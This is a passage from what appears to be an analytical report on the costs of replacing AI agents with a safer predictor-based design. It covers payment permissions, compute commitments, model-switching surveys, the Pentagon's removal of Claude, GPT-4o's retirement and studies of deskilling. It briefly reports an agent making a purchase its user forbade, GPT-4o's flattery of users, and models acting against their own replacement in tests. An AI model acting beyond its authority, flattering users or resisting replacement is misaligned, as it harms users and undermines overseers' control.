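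Newer products may change this quickly. *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026) reports Meta's statement that 10 million Americans downloaded its Muse agent in 40 days and that purchases through it averaged over $200. The download count does not show how many people bought anything or how much they let the agent decide. Mastercard's digital chief expects shoppers to trust agents gradually, as they use them (PYMNTS, *Mastercard Bets Shoppers Will Trust AI Agents One Purchase at a Time*, 2026).

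No payment standard has become dominant yet, and PYMNTS predicts in *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) that none will. McConvey (2026) reports in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* that the three companies are working to make their schemes compatible. A safer design that arrived now would therefore face many partnerships and standards in payments, but few established habits so far.

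### Proving what an agent may do

A payment can be valid even if the agent had no permission to make it. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a customer who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent can buy it anyway, and does, because the customer approved a standing access token weeks earlier. The shop sees only a valid token, and the instruction not to buy stays in the agent provider's system.

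The proposed remedy is a signed record that ties the customer, the agent and the task together and that other companies can check before each action. Several groups are building parts of this. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol attaches a signed identity to an agent's web requests, which AP2 does not do, according to Eco. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported that EMVCo, which maintains the chip card standards, is developing a way for banks and shops to see what a customer authorized. It is too early to tell how widely companies will use that framework.

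In July 2026, Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, a bill that would define a "custodial user agent". Such an agent's authority would have to be documented, limited and revocable, and the agent would generally have to keep a real-time record of its actions. The definition depends on what a system may do for its user and not on how its developers trained it, so an agent built around an honest predictor could qualify.

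Permission records could help a safer design even before it replaces existing agents. A guardrail can't judge whether a payment would be harmful without information about what the user wanted, and a signed limit gives it something definite to check. An adviser would need much less of this infrastructure, since it only has to read records.

### Running agents overnight and charging by the task

Some vendors also run the harness for their customers. With Anthropic's Managed Agents, the customer supplies instructions and tools, and Anthropic runs the agent on its own infrastructure, so the agent can keep working after the customer's staff go home. Large firms such as Uber can build such systems themselves. An AI that advises a clerk has little use for overnight hosting, because it runs only when somebody asks it a question.

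A company that charges per completed task also assumes that its software will finish the job. Intercom, which sells customer-service software, charges $0.99 for each conversation that its agent Fin resolves. It counts a conversation as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. In late 2025, Intercom said Fin was resolving about a million conversations a week, which comes to roughly $50 million a year at that price.

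A predictor that advised clerks would not resolve conversations itself, so its vendor would have to charge another way, perhaps by the question. A safer agent could be sold by the task, and the buyer would not need to care how it worked. But paying only for resolved conversations penalizes caution. At $0.99 per resolution, an agent that resolves 70 of every 100 conversations earns its vendor $69.30. If a safer agent passed ten of those 70 to a clerk because it was unsure, its vendor would earn $59.40, or 14% less. Paying for justified referrals as well would remove much of this disadvantage.

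### Anthropic's computing commitments

Data centers are by far the largest investment. On November 2, 2026, Anthropic disclosed about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). An amendment eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026).

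Anthropic does not owe all of this now, and some of it may never fall due. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) breaks down the November 2 figure:

| Part of the commitments | Amount |
|---|---|
| Due within 12 months of September 30, 2026 | $69.8 billion |
| Due by the end of 2030, including the first 12 months | $447.5 billion |
| Due almost entirely between 2031 and 2045 | The remaining $447.9 billion |
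| Share of the total that depends on conditions or that a party may terminate | $213.8 billion |

Large computing contracts vary in how firmly they bind the buyer. Either side could end Anthropic's nearly $45 billion deal with SpaceX on 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Anthropic has also promised Google at least $121.3 billion and Amazon $110 billion, which it must pay, with some exceptions, even if it doesn't use the capacity.

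These promises put Anthropic under pressure to increase its revenue. It took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $68 billion at an annual rate. That is slightly less than the computing payments due over the next year. From October 2027 to the end of 2030, the payments average about $116 billion a year. Anthropic would need to increase its revenue by about 70% to cover them, before paying its staff. Revenue rose 47% in the third quarter alone, so that increase is well within reach if growth continues. Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

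But the revenue in this arithmetic need not come from agents. Anthropic already spreads its work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Chips that train and run today's models could also train and run a predictor, because it too is a neural network. Most of the chips that these data centers will use in the late 2030s do not exist yet.

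The value of the chips still depends on demand. An agent calls its model many times to finish one task, while a clerk might ask an adviser a single question. If advisers replaced agents everywhere, the chips would work as well as before but might stand idle. A vendor with capacity to fill therefore has more reason to sell agents, at least until a safer design can do as much work.

### How much value would survive

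The estimates below are judgments rather than measurements, and they assume that the safer design works well. There is no separate column for a guardrail because it would leave the agents in place, and nearly all these assets would keep their value.

| Asset | Value left if a predictor only advises people | Value left with a new agent built around a predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centers | Most, if demand holds up | Nearly all |
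| Card networks and shops' payment accounts | Nearly all | Nearly all |
| Mandates that a person approves at checkout | Most | Most |
| Unattended payment mandates | Little | Most |
| Agent identities and records of authority | Some | Most |
| Hosting for unattended agents | Little | Some to most, depending on the harness |
| Contracts priced per completed task | Little | Most, but with a penalty for caution |

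The most expensive assets are thus among the least specific to agents. The highly specific ones cost less, but they are what allows an AI model to reduce labor costs. Replacing today's agents with an adviser would lose that saving, while replacing them with a new agent could keep most of it. The investment record therefore favors a version of Scientist AI that acts as an agent, which LawZero has not yet shown how to build safely.

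### Why money already spent still matters

In principle, past spending should not affect the choice of design. Suppose a vendor has spent $500 million developing agents that will earn $100 million a year after running costs. A safer design would earn $130 million a year, after running costs and the cost of developing it. The vendor should switch, because the $500 million is gone whichever it chooses. The same applies to payments it has promised and would still owe under either design.

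Debt can keep a vendor from switching to a safer design. Suppose the vendor owes lenders $90 million a year, and the safer design would earn only $40 million in its first year while customers moved over. Unless somebody lends the vendor the other $50 million, it must keep selling agents or default. Such debts are growing. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a reported plan by the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to raise about $36 billion, buy Google's chips through a separate company and lease them to Anthropic. The chipmaker Broadcom would partly protect the lenders against a fall in the chips' resale value, which suggests that even flexible assets can lose value quickly.

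A vendor whose contracts require it to pay for computing capacity anyway loses little by selling the unused part cheaply, so it can cut its prices when a safer rival appears. A rival without such capacity must pay for every hour of computing it uses. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that too little capacity could send customers to competitors, while too much could leave the company unable to pay for it. He said that Anthropic therefore plans around a scenario of unusually low growth.

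Managers may also avoid switching to protect their careers, since it may mean admitting a mistake. In a 1976 experiment, the organizational researcher Barry Staw had business students allocate a company's research money between two divisions. When the chosen division then did badly, students who had chosen it themselves gave it more money than students who took over after someone else had chosen it. An executive who persuaded the board to build everything around agents might similarly ask to keep them for another year.

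Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which could weaken these pressures a little. Its directors must weigh stockholders' returns against a public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). This lets them choose a safer design that earns less, but it does not cancel the payments.

### Memory and harness as ties to a vendor

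Customers have sunk investments too. Harrison Chase, who runs LangChain, argues that an agent's stored memory ties customers to a vendor more than its model does. gu-log's *Harrison Chase Says You Don't Own Your Memory Without an Open Harness* (2026) reports that he considers Anthropic's Managed Agents the worst case, because the vendor holds both the harness and the long-term memory. Chase has an interest in this view because LangChain was launching a competing harness (RDCO, *Your Harness, Your Memory*, 2026).

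Some evidence supports the idea that models bind customers less. Messer (2026), in *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network*, reports that the share of large firms using three or more model families rose from 68% to 81%. This shows that many firms can connect more than one model, though using several is not the same as replacing one. Messer compares the harness to PL/SQL, Oracle's extension of the standard database language SQL. Companies wrote decades of business rules in PL/SQL, then found that leaving Oracle meant rewriting them all.

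Memory seems easier to move than Chase suggests. Since March 2026, Google's Gemini has been able to import what ChatGPT or Claude has stored in memory about a user, according to *Own the memory, not just the model*. Firms can also keep an agent's memory in a database they already own, as the investment firm Activant Capital notes, although they must recompute its numerical search index whenever they change the model that produces the index. The law could also help. Dorri and Zwick (2025) propose in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships* that rights to move and delete data reduce the power a company gains by remembering more than its customers do, but they do not test this theory.

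The harness is probably the stronger tie. The software engineer Addy Osmani writes in *Agent Harness Engineering* that the right harness depends on a team's own history of failures, so nobody can download it. For example, after its agent refunded the same kettle twice, the shop may have added a rule to check for earlier refunds. Hundreds of such rules could accumulate, and few people might remember the reason for each.

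This matters differently for a new design than for another vendor's agent. A predictor could use the old memory as evidence. For example, it could weigh a note that one courier always rejects claims without a photograph against that courier's actual replies. But much of a harness is instructions, which a predictor would not simply obey, so engineers would have to turn them into explicit goals and limits. The shop could make that easier by recording the failure behind each rule, because a case such as the double refund can be used to test a system of any design.

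## Surveys and cases of organisations replacing one AI model with another

The shop's owner can only guess how long it would take to adapt hundreds of accumulated rules to a different model, but many companies have replaced a model, and surveys have asked them how much work it took. In 2026, the US Department of Defense removed Anthropic's Claude from systems that its staff depended on. OpenAI had earlier withdrawn a popular model from its customers. All of these organizations moved from one conventional model to another, so their experience is better evidence about switching vendors than about switching to a new design.

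### What replacing a model costs

In October 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat surveyed people who work on AI for companies with at least 100 employees. Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, reported that 47% of respondents said their company had replaced the model in a production system in the past 12 months while keeping the surrounding application. A production system is one that customers or employees already use. The last column below is calculated from the survey's figures:

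| Result of the swap | Share of companies that swapped | Share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Took almost no effort | 13% | 6% |
| Took a few weeks or more of extra engineering | 70% | 33% |
| Took more than a month (included in the row above) | 36% | 17% |
| New model did as well as the old one or better | 55% | 26% |
| Worse performance forced rework, or the company went back to the old model | 45% | 21% |

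These percentages are uncertain because VentureBeat's surveys are fairly small and their respondents choose to take part. The June survey on managing agents had 101 respondents, according to VentureBeat's *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up*. In August, 162 companies named their main agent platform. If the October sample was about that size, only about 76 respondents had swapped a model, and chance alone could shift the 45% by 11 percentage points in either direction.

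The companies that switched models may have been the ones that expected it to be easy, in which case the rest would find it harder. But the other 53% were not necessarily locked in, since some may have been satisfied with their model and others may have had no production system to change.

Engineers write prompts, tools and tests to suit one model, and another model may respond to them differently. PayPal found that customizing a model made switching models harder. It had further trained a small model on its own examples to help shoppers research and buy products. Ren Zhang, who leads PayPal's AI products, said the company later decided to do less of this training, partly because it would have to repeat it for each new model. Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the file-storage company Box, said the harness now affects results more than the choice among leading models does.

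A few weeks of engineering is a modest cost for a large company. If four engineers spend six weeks on a swap and each costs $15,000 a month, the total is $90,000. A new model that is 20% cheaper to run would repay that within a year if the company had been spending more than $450,000 a year on the old one. In the earlier accident example, adding $90,000 to the first-year cost of a safer design would raise the liability needed to justify it from about $28 million to about $33 million. Most of that first-year cost would still be the $0.5 million in lost earnings.

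However, companies tend to underestimate the work of switching. In a survey published by Zapier and described in the trade magazine Pipeline, 41% of business leaders thought they could change AI vendors in two to five business days, and another 13% thought they could do it in one. Two-thirds had tried to move between AI platforms. Zapier says 58% of those attempts failed or took significantly more effort than expected, and the rest went smoothly. Zapier sells software that is supposed to make switching easier, so it benefits if people think switching is hard. But its 58% is not far from VentureBeat's 45%, given that the two surveys asked different questions.

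A system built on a different principle would probably take longer to install than another conventional model. The companies in these surveys could send the new model the same kinds of instructions as the old one and get back the same kinds of output. But a bank that replaced an agent with a predictor would have to decide what probability of fraud should stop a payment, and who should handle the stopped payments. An agent built around the predictor could come with those decisions already made, but the bank would still have to test them.

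### Using several models and leaving one

Many companies try to avoid depending on a single vendor. Messer reported growing use of several model families, and other surveys have found a similar pattern. Plumb (2026), in *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*, reported that the median company runs three agent-management platforms at once. Companies did this in large part to avoid lock-in, and also because they doubted vendors' security.

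In a survey of chief information officers by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), 78% of companies used OpenAI's models in production and 44% used Anthropic's, so at least 22% used both. But many companies assign different jobs to different models. Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, sends repetitive work to small models and open-ended work to larger ones. If Upwork lost one of these models, it might still have to rebuild the applications that relied on that model.

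Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, found that 52 of 75 companies using OpenAI's platform had made it their main one, compared with 17 of 45 using Anthropic's. A safer design could therefore enter many companies as a second or third platform, which requires much less commitment from the buyer. It would not displace the existing platforms until those companies started moving important work to it.

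Market shares can change quickly too. *Chinese AI Models Overtake American Rivals* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that by August 2026, Chinese models were handling more than 60% of the text that passed through OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers reach many companies' models through one account. This figure doesn't measure how many users left American models. If Chinese models started with 20 of 100 users and the service then gained 100 more, all of whom chose Chinese models, their share would rise to 60% without anyone switching.

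Retention data, which follow the same customers over time, are more informative but much scarcer. In December 2025, OpenRouter and a16z published a study that grouped users by the month they first used a model. Most groups shrank quickly. The most loyal groups were early users of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, about 40% of whom were still using the model in the fifth month. The study's explanation was that users stay with the first model that can do a job they care about, and have less reason to stay with one that arrives later.

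If that is right, a safer design would keep more users if it were the first to do something well, such as giving probabilities that a bank or a scientist could rely on. But the data do not show that companies in general change models this often. OpenRouter's users have chosen a service that makes switching easy, and the study counted people who tried a model once and people who upgraded to its successor alike as lost users.

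Changing vendors seems much rarer than changing models. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed about 150 technical leaders in mid-2025. Over the previous year, 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same vendor, 23% had changed nothing, and 11% had switched vendors. About one change in seven was a change of vendor. VentureBeat's 47% combines both kinds of change, so it may consist largely of upgrades. Upgrades are weak evidence that a newcomer could win customers, although a customer could adopt a safer design from its existing vendor through an upgrade.

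### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

Claude was the first AI model that the US military approved for its classified networks, and at the start of 2026 it was the only large language model publicly known to be running there. It was part of Maven Smart System, software from the contractor Palantir that analyzes intelligence and helps select targets. The Department of Defense wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to let the military use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

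In late February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and gave it six months to hand over its services to another provider (Bloomberg Government, *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors*, 2026). The formal order came a few days later; Air Force Times dates it to March 3, while Rozouvan and Barton, in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*, date the department's letter to March 4. The deadline therefore fell at the end of August or in early September.

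Officials expected the change to be difficult. One had told Axios in February that Claude would be "an enormous pain in the ass to disentangle" (*Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment*, 2026). Joe Saunders, whose company RunSafe Security works for the government, said in March that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir called it "simple to swap out the models", but everything built around Claude would need rewiring and its users would need retraining.

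Much of the early resistance came from those users. Air Force Times reported that some staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows. Developers did not want to lose agents they had made to search large amounts of data, and some people had gone back to searching by hand in tools such as Excel. Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven, which contained prompts and workflows made with Claude Code. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, hoping the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Delay made sense for anyone who thought the order might be reversed, because those who complied quickly would then have had to do the work twice.

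Other organizations moved sooner. McNamee reported that defense technology companies were dropping Claude soon after the order, while the military continued to use it in its campaign against Iran until a replacement was ready. The Marine Corps said on March 20 that it would not use Claude in Maven. In June, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for classified systems.

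By late August, the department had removed 90% of Anthropic's products and expected to finish by the end of September, according to BFM.ru's *Пентагон попрощается с Anthropic к концу сентября*. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, two weeks later, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved and that Maven had been moved "months ago". The figure had barely changed, so either the last tenth was slow to move or 90% was a rough estimate. Neither article explains what the percentage counted, and 90% of programs could be much less than 90% of the work.

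The department confirmed in early October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), which carried the BBC's report, said that the military had used Claude to analyze intelligence through Maven and had to move to other models. According to hronika.info's *Anthropic в чёрном списке, однако всё ещё на посту* (2026), the BBC's sources, who included former military personnel and contractors, said the military had still been using Claude the week before. They contradicted Michael if they meant its use in Maven, but both accounts could be true if they meant the last tenth of the systems.

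Reports also disagree about the delay. Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) put it at over a month and said nobody had explained it. The Korean news site iNews24 put it at about two months and blamed the number of systems that contained Claude. The shorter estimate fits the dates better, since the end of August and the BBC's report on October 5 are only about five weeks apart. The courts may also have contributed to the delay, because staff who wanted Claude back had some reason to wait for a ruling. An appeals court upheld the blacklisting by two votes to one on September 25, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

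Even with the delay, the removal took just over seven months, well under the 12 to 18 months that Saunders had predicted for certification. The department treated the work as urgent, and within hours of the blacklisting OpenAI had announced an agreement to supply its classified networks. Saunders was also describing the replacement of a whole system, whereas the department kept Maven and replaced only its models. I therefore think this is good evidence that a determined organization can replace a deeply embedded model faster than its contractors expect.

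There is much less evidence about how well the replacements work. Michael said the change had "been great", that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and that xAI's Grok was faster than both. He had led the department's negotiations with Anthropic, so he had an interest in calling the change a success. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said the change had not disrupted operations, but he was speaking as a contractor to the US military, as Belfiore (2026) noted in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*. The people who complained in March had interests too, since they had put effort into learning Claude and would have to start again.

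One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could produce as much work as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the government's GenAI.mil platform, where users could not build agents or connect the AI to an inbox. Claude might have been just as slow there, so the comparison is limited evidence against the new models. A fair test would give the old and new models the same tasks in the same software, and the department has not published one.

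It is also unclear how far the military had relied on Claude as an agent. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that Claude worked more like a chatbot on top of existing software and had no connection to weapons, but Air Force Times described developers who had built agents with it. Both accounts may be right about different parts of the military. If most people there used Claude to summarize documents, replacing it would have been easier than replacing an agent that pays suppliers or settles refunds.

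The order showed what compulsion can achieve, but it did not reflect a preference for safety. The department had rejected the old vendor's limits on use and wanted fewer restrictions from the next one. The court's majority accepted Hegseth's argument that "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" could cause military operations to fail. The department might object to a guardrail for the same reason. A vendor could answer part of the objection by letting the buyer set the threshold for blocking an action and specifying what happens after a block. But if the buyer could raise the threshold without limit, the guardrail would offer little protection to anyone else.

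The experience may still make later changes easier. Michael called it a mistake to have relied on a single model and said the department now wanted several. Adding a fourth vendor's model to software that already works with three will probably take less effort, and the staff have learned how to migrate between models. This resembles the "cost ratchet" in the model of health-care adoption. That preparation would help a safer agent from LawZero or another developer if it had a conventional interface, but it would help a non-agentic predictor less.

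### OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o

A vendor can replace a model without asking its customers. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in ChatGPT and removed several older models, including GPT-4o, without warning. Many users protested, including some who had relied on GPT-4o for creative writing or companionship and found its successor cold. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers. The protest kept the model available for about six more months, until OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, with two weeks' notice.

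GPT-4o had a reputation for flattery. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update within days of releasing it because it made the model agree with users and praise them too readily. When the company launched GPT-5, it reported that flattering replies had fallen from 14.5% to under 6% in tests designed to provoke them. But OpenAI's main stated reason for removing the old models was that users would no longer have to choose from a confusing list, because GPT-5 would switch automatically between quick answers and longer reasoning.

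Reduced flattery therefore seems to have mattered more as a cause of the protest than as a reason for the replacement. Safety may have played a larger part in the final retirement. In January 2026, OpenAI publicly explained the retirement by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The Wall Street Journal reported the following month that officials had also told colleagues the model's potential for harm was difficult to contain. By then, families had sued OpenAI over suicides and delusions they linked to GPT-4o.

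The 0.1% understates how attached people were, because only paying subscribers could still select the model. If about one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be about 2% of those who had the choice. Even so, the great majority of people who could have kept GPT-4o had stopped using it within six months. Few of them needed to rebuild anything, since the chat window stayed the same. Companies that used GPT-4o in their own software through OpenAI's API kept access to it in August 2025, so the case provides almost no evidence about how they would react to a sudden removal.

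The resistance came from users, although some models have also acted against their own replacement in contrived tests. Some users missed, among other things, the warmth and agreement that made GPT-4o less safe. In the accident example, a firm keeps its agents because other people bear most of the harm, but here the user may bear the harm and still prefer the product that causes it. Similarly, a shop owner might prefer an old agent that simply reported it had settled a refund claim to a predictor that gives a 60% probability that the claim is valid, even if the old agent was wrong more often.

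OpenAI responded to the complaints partly by making GPT-5 warmer a week after the launch, and said its tests showed no increase in flattery. Developers of a safer design may similarly be able to change its manner without reducing its safety, provided they test for both.

A large vendor that adopted a safer design could move hundreds of millions of people to it by changing a default setting. Buyers would not have to coordinate, which was the problem that worried Farrell and Saloner. But the vendor would have to resist pressure to change the setting back. OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days after complaints that were largely about tone, and its paying customers could cancel at any time. A design that refused more requests or took longer would give customers stronger reasons to leave, unless the vendor's rivals had to make the same change.

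## Studies of human skill and staffing after AI takes over the work

Execution capacity is an organization's ability to do a piece of work with its own people if it loses its AI. OpenAI could restore GPT-4o within days because it still had the model, but a shop that wants its refund clerks to do the work again may find that they have taken other jobs, or that those who stayed are out of practice.

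Scientist AI would need skilled staff most if it only gave advice. If its predictor estimated a 60% probability that a refund claim was valid, a clerk would have to decide whether to pay and notice if the estimate was clearly wrong. Scientist AI would need fewer people if it were used as a guardrail, but someone would still have to deal with the payments it blocked. An agent built around the predictor would need about as few people as today's agents do.

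As an invented example, suppose a shop has 20 clerks when it installs its agent, a fifth of the remaining clerks leave each year, and the shop replaces none of them. It has about ten clerks after three years and two after ten. If hiring and training a clerk costs $6,000, rebuilding the team costs about $60,000 after three years and $108,000 after ten. Wages for 20 clerks at $40,000 each are $800,000 a year, so in normal times wages would deter the owner from going back to clerks more than retraining would. In an emergency, the time needed to hire and train clerks matters more, because a shop with nobody to take over cannot switch off a dangerous agent without also stopping the refunds it handles.

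### Learning with and without an assistant

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether programmers still learn when AI helps them. They studied 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, one of which was to write a timer that kept counting while other functions ran. Half of them could consult a chat assistant that saw their code and could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

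The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it 67%, according to Anthropic, which supported the research. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but chance could easily explain that difference. The score gap was widest on debugging questions, probably because the programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. Debugging is one of the skills people need most when they check an AI's code.

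Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI group and found six ways of using the assistant:

| How the programmers used AI | Number of people | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got code first, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
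| Left all the coding to AI | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with a few questions, then left the coding to AI | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The seven who asked only about concepts used the assistant much as a clerk might use a non-agentic adviser, and they scored about as well as the programmers without AI. This suggests that an adviser would harm its users' skills less than an agent would. The evidence is weak because the groups were tiny and the programmers chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have been better learners anyway. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than their chat assistant did, because people who use agents do not have to work out what to ask.

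Later research also suggests that the effect depends on how people use AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. They asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once the AI was removed. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Among most users, those who showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, but this was not true among users who had qualified for elite contests. The elite users may have used AI without letting it replace their practice.

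All three studies are about learning something new, so they are more relevant to the clerks a shop will need in five years than to the experienced clerks it has now.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

Some of the best evidence on skills that people already have comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist looks for growths in the bowel through a camera. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In Poland, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four centers that had introduced such software. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that in procedures done without AI, the endoscopists found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the software arrived and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

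The software may not have caused the whole decline. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the endoscopists may have been more rushed or tired. He also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they might have changed their habits instead. Another expert pointed out that the department had undergone major changes during the study. Because more than half of the later procedures used AI, the patients examined without it may also have differed from the earlier ones.

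A Norwegian trial took the software away again. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 procedures before, during and after their use of AI. They counted the share of procedures in which the endoscopist found a growth of at least 5 millimeters:

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
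|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the software than before they had it. Pedersen and colleagues think the Polish effect may be temporary, because Budzyń's team tested endoscopists who were still using AI for other patients. The Norwegian design more closely resembles a hospital removing its AI altogether.

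The trial does not rule out a meaningful loss, though, because its margin of error for the experienced endoscopists allows a fall from 28% to about 23%. The software also gave this group no measurable benefit while they had it, so they may never have come to rely on it. Endoscopists with AI still perform the whole examination themselves, whereas a clerk whose agent settles every refund gets no practice, so skills could fade faster in the shop than in either hospital study.

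### A ban, some outages and four days without AI

Sudden withdrawals of AI show what people can do without it when they have had no time to prepare. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, then lifted the ban four weeks later. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compared Italian software developers with developers in Austria, France and Spain, using their public activity on the code-sharing site GitHub. Over the first four working days, experienced Italian developers produced about as much as before, though slightly less on routine tasks such as fixing bugs. Less experienced Italian developers became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two days, and the quality of their work improved. They may have been losing more time to ChatGPT's mistakes than its help saved.

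An earlier version of the study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), stressed instead that developers who listed an employer or other organization were half as likely as usual to release software in the first two business days, but recovered quickly.

*Beyond Code* (2025) covered 16 weeks and found that Italian developers' output fell by 6.4% during the ChatGPT ban, relative to similar developers in France and Portugal. Output returned to its earlier level once the ban ended. The longer period may explain some of the disagreement, since developers could spend the first few days finishing work already under way.

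Neither result is good evidence about lost skills. ChatGPT had been out for only four months, so few people had had time to forget much, and Italians could still use rival assistants or disguise their location. People probably depend on AI more today, because agents do much larger parts of the work.

More recent outages show that how much an outage disrupts a firm depends on where in its work the firm uses AI. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, collected 5,868 outages at 30 AI providers and compared them with the activity of automated traders on the Ethereum blockchain. On the day of an eight-hour disruption, the number of traders releasing new trading programs fell by about a third. It was low again two days later and rebounded on the third day. Programs already in use kept trading as usual, because they have to act within milliseconds and do not wait for a language model. A refund agent calls its model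 at every step, so it would stop as soon as the model did.

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) similarly found in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* that stock trading declined during ChatGPT outages. But people can keep what they learn from an assistant. Wu cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which customer-support workers who had used AI for several months kept their faster pace during outages. They had kept answering customers themselves, so they could learn from its suggestions. Of the jobs in these studies, theirs is the closest to the work at the shop, which is encouraging for a firm that keeps its clerks involved.

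In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten heavy users in South Korea to spend four working days without language models. The participants put off tasks, accepted lower standards and underestimated how long their work would take. One described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug". Some also understood their work better, or found that colleagues gave better help than AI had. Oh and colleagues interpret the difficulties mainly as signs that people had reorganized their work around AI, rather than as proof of lost skill. The study had no comparison group and deliberately recruited dependent users.

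Some people would rather not go back to working without AI. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI, reported that more developers were declining to join its productivity study for this reason. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, a quarter to a third of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. The Pentagon staff who went back to searching in Excel still knew how to do it but disliked it. A firm that replaced its agents with an adviser might therefore face resistance from the employees it had kept.

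### Hiring, rehiring and enrollment

Skills also disappear when the people who have them leave and aren't replaced. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that firms that cut experienced staff can maintain their output while losing the ability to recover when something breaks. If so, ordinary productivity figures would not reveal the loss before a failure.

Young workers seem to have been affected first. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from the American payroll company ADP and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work since late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Technology firms were also cutting back in those years after a hiring boom, but the gap remained in comparisons of workers within the same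 firm. A company that hires fewer beginners keeps its capacity to do the work for now but loses it as its experienced staff retire.

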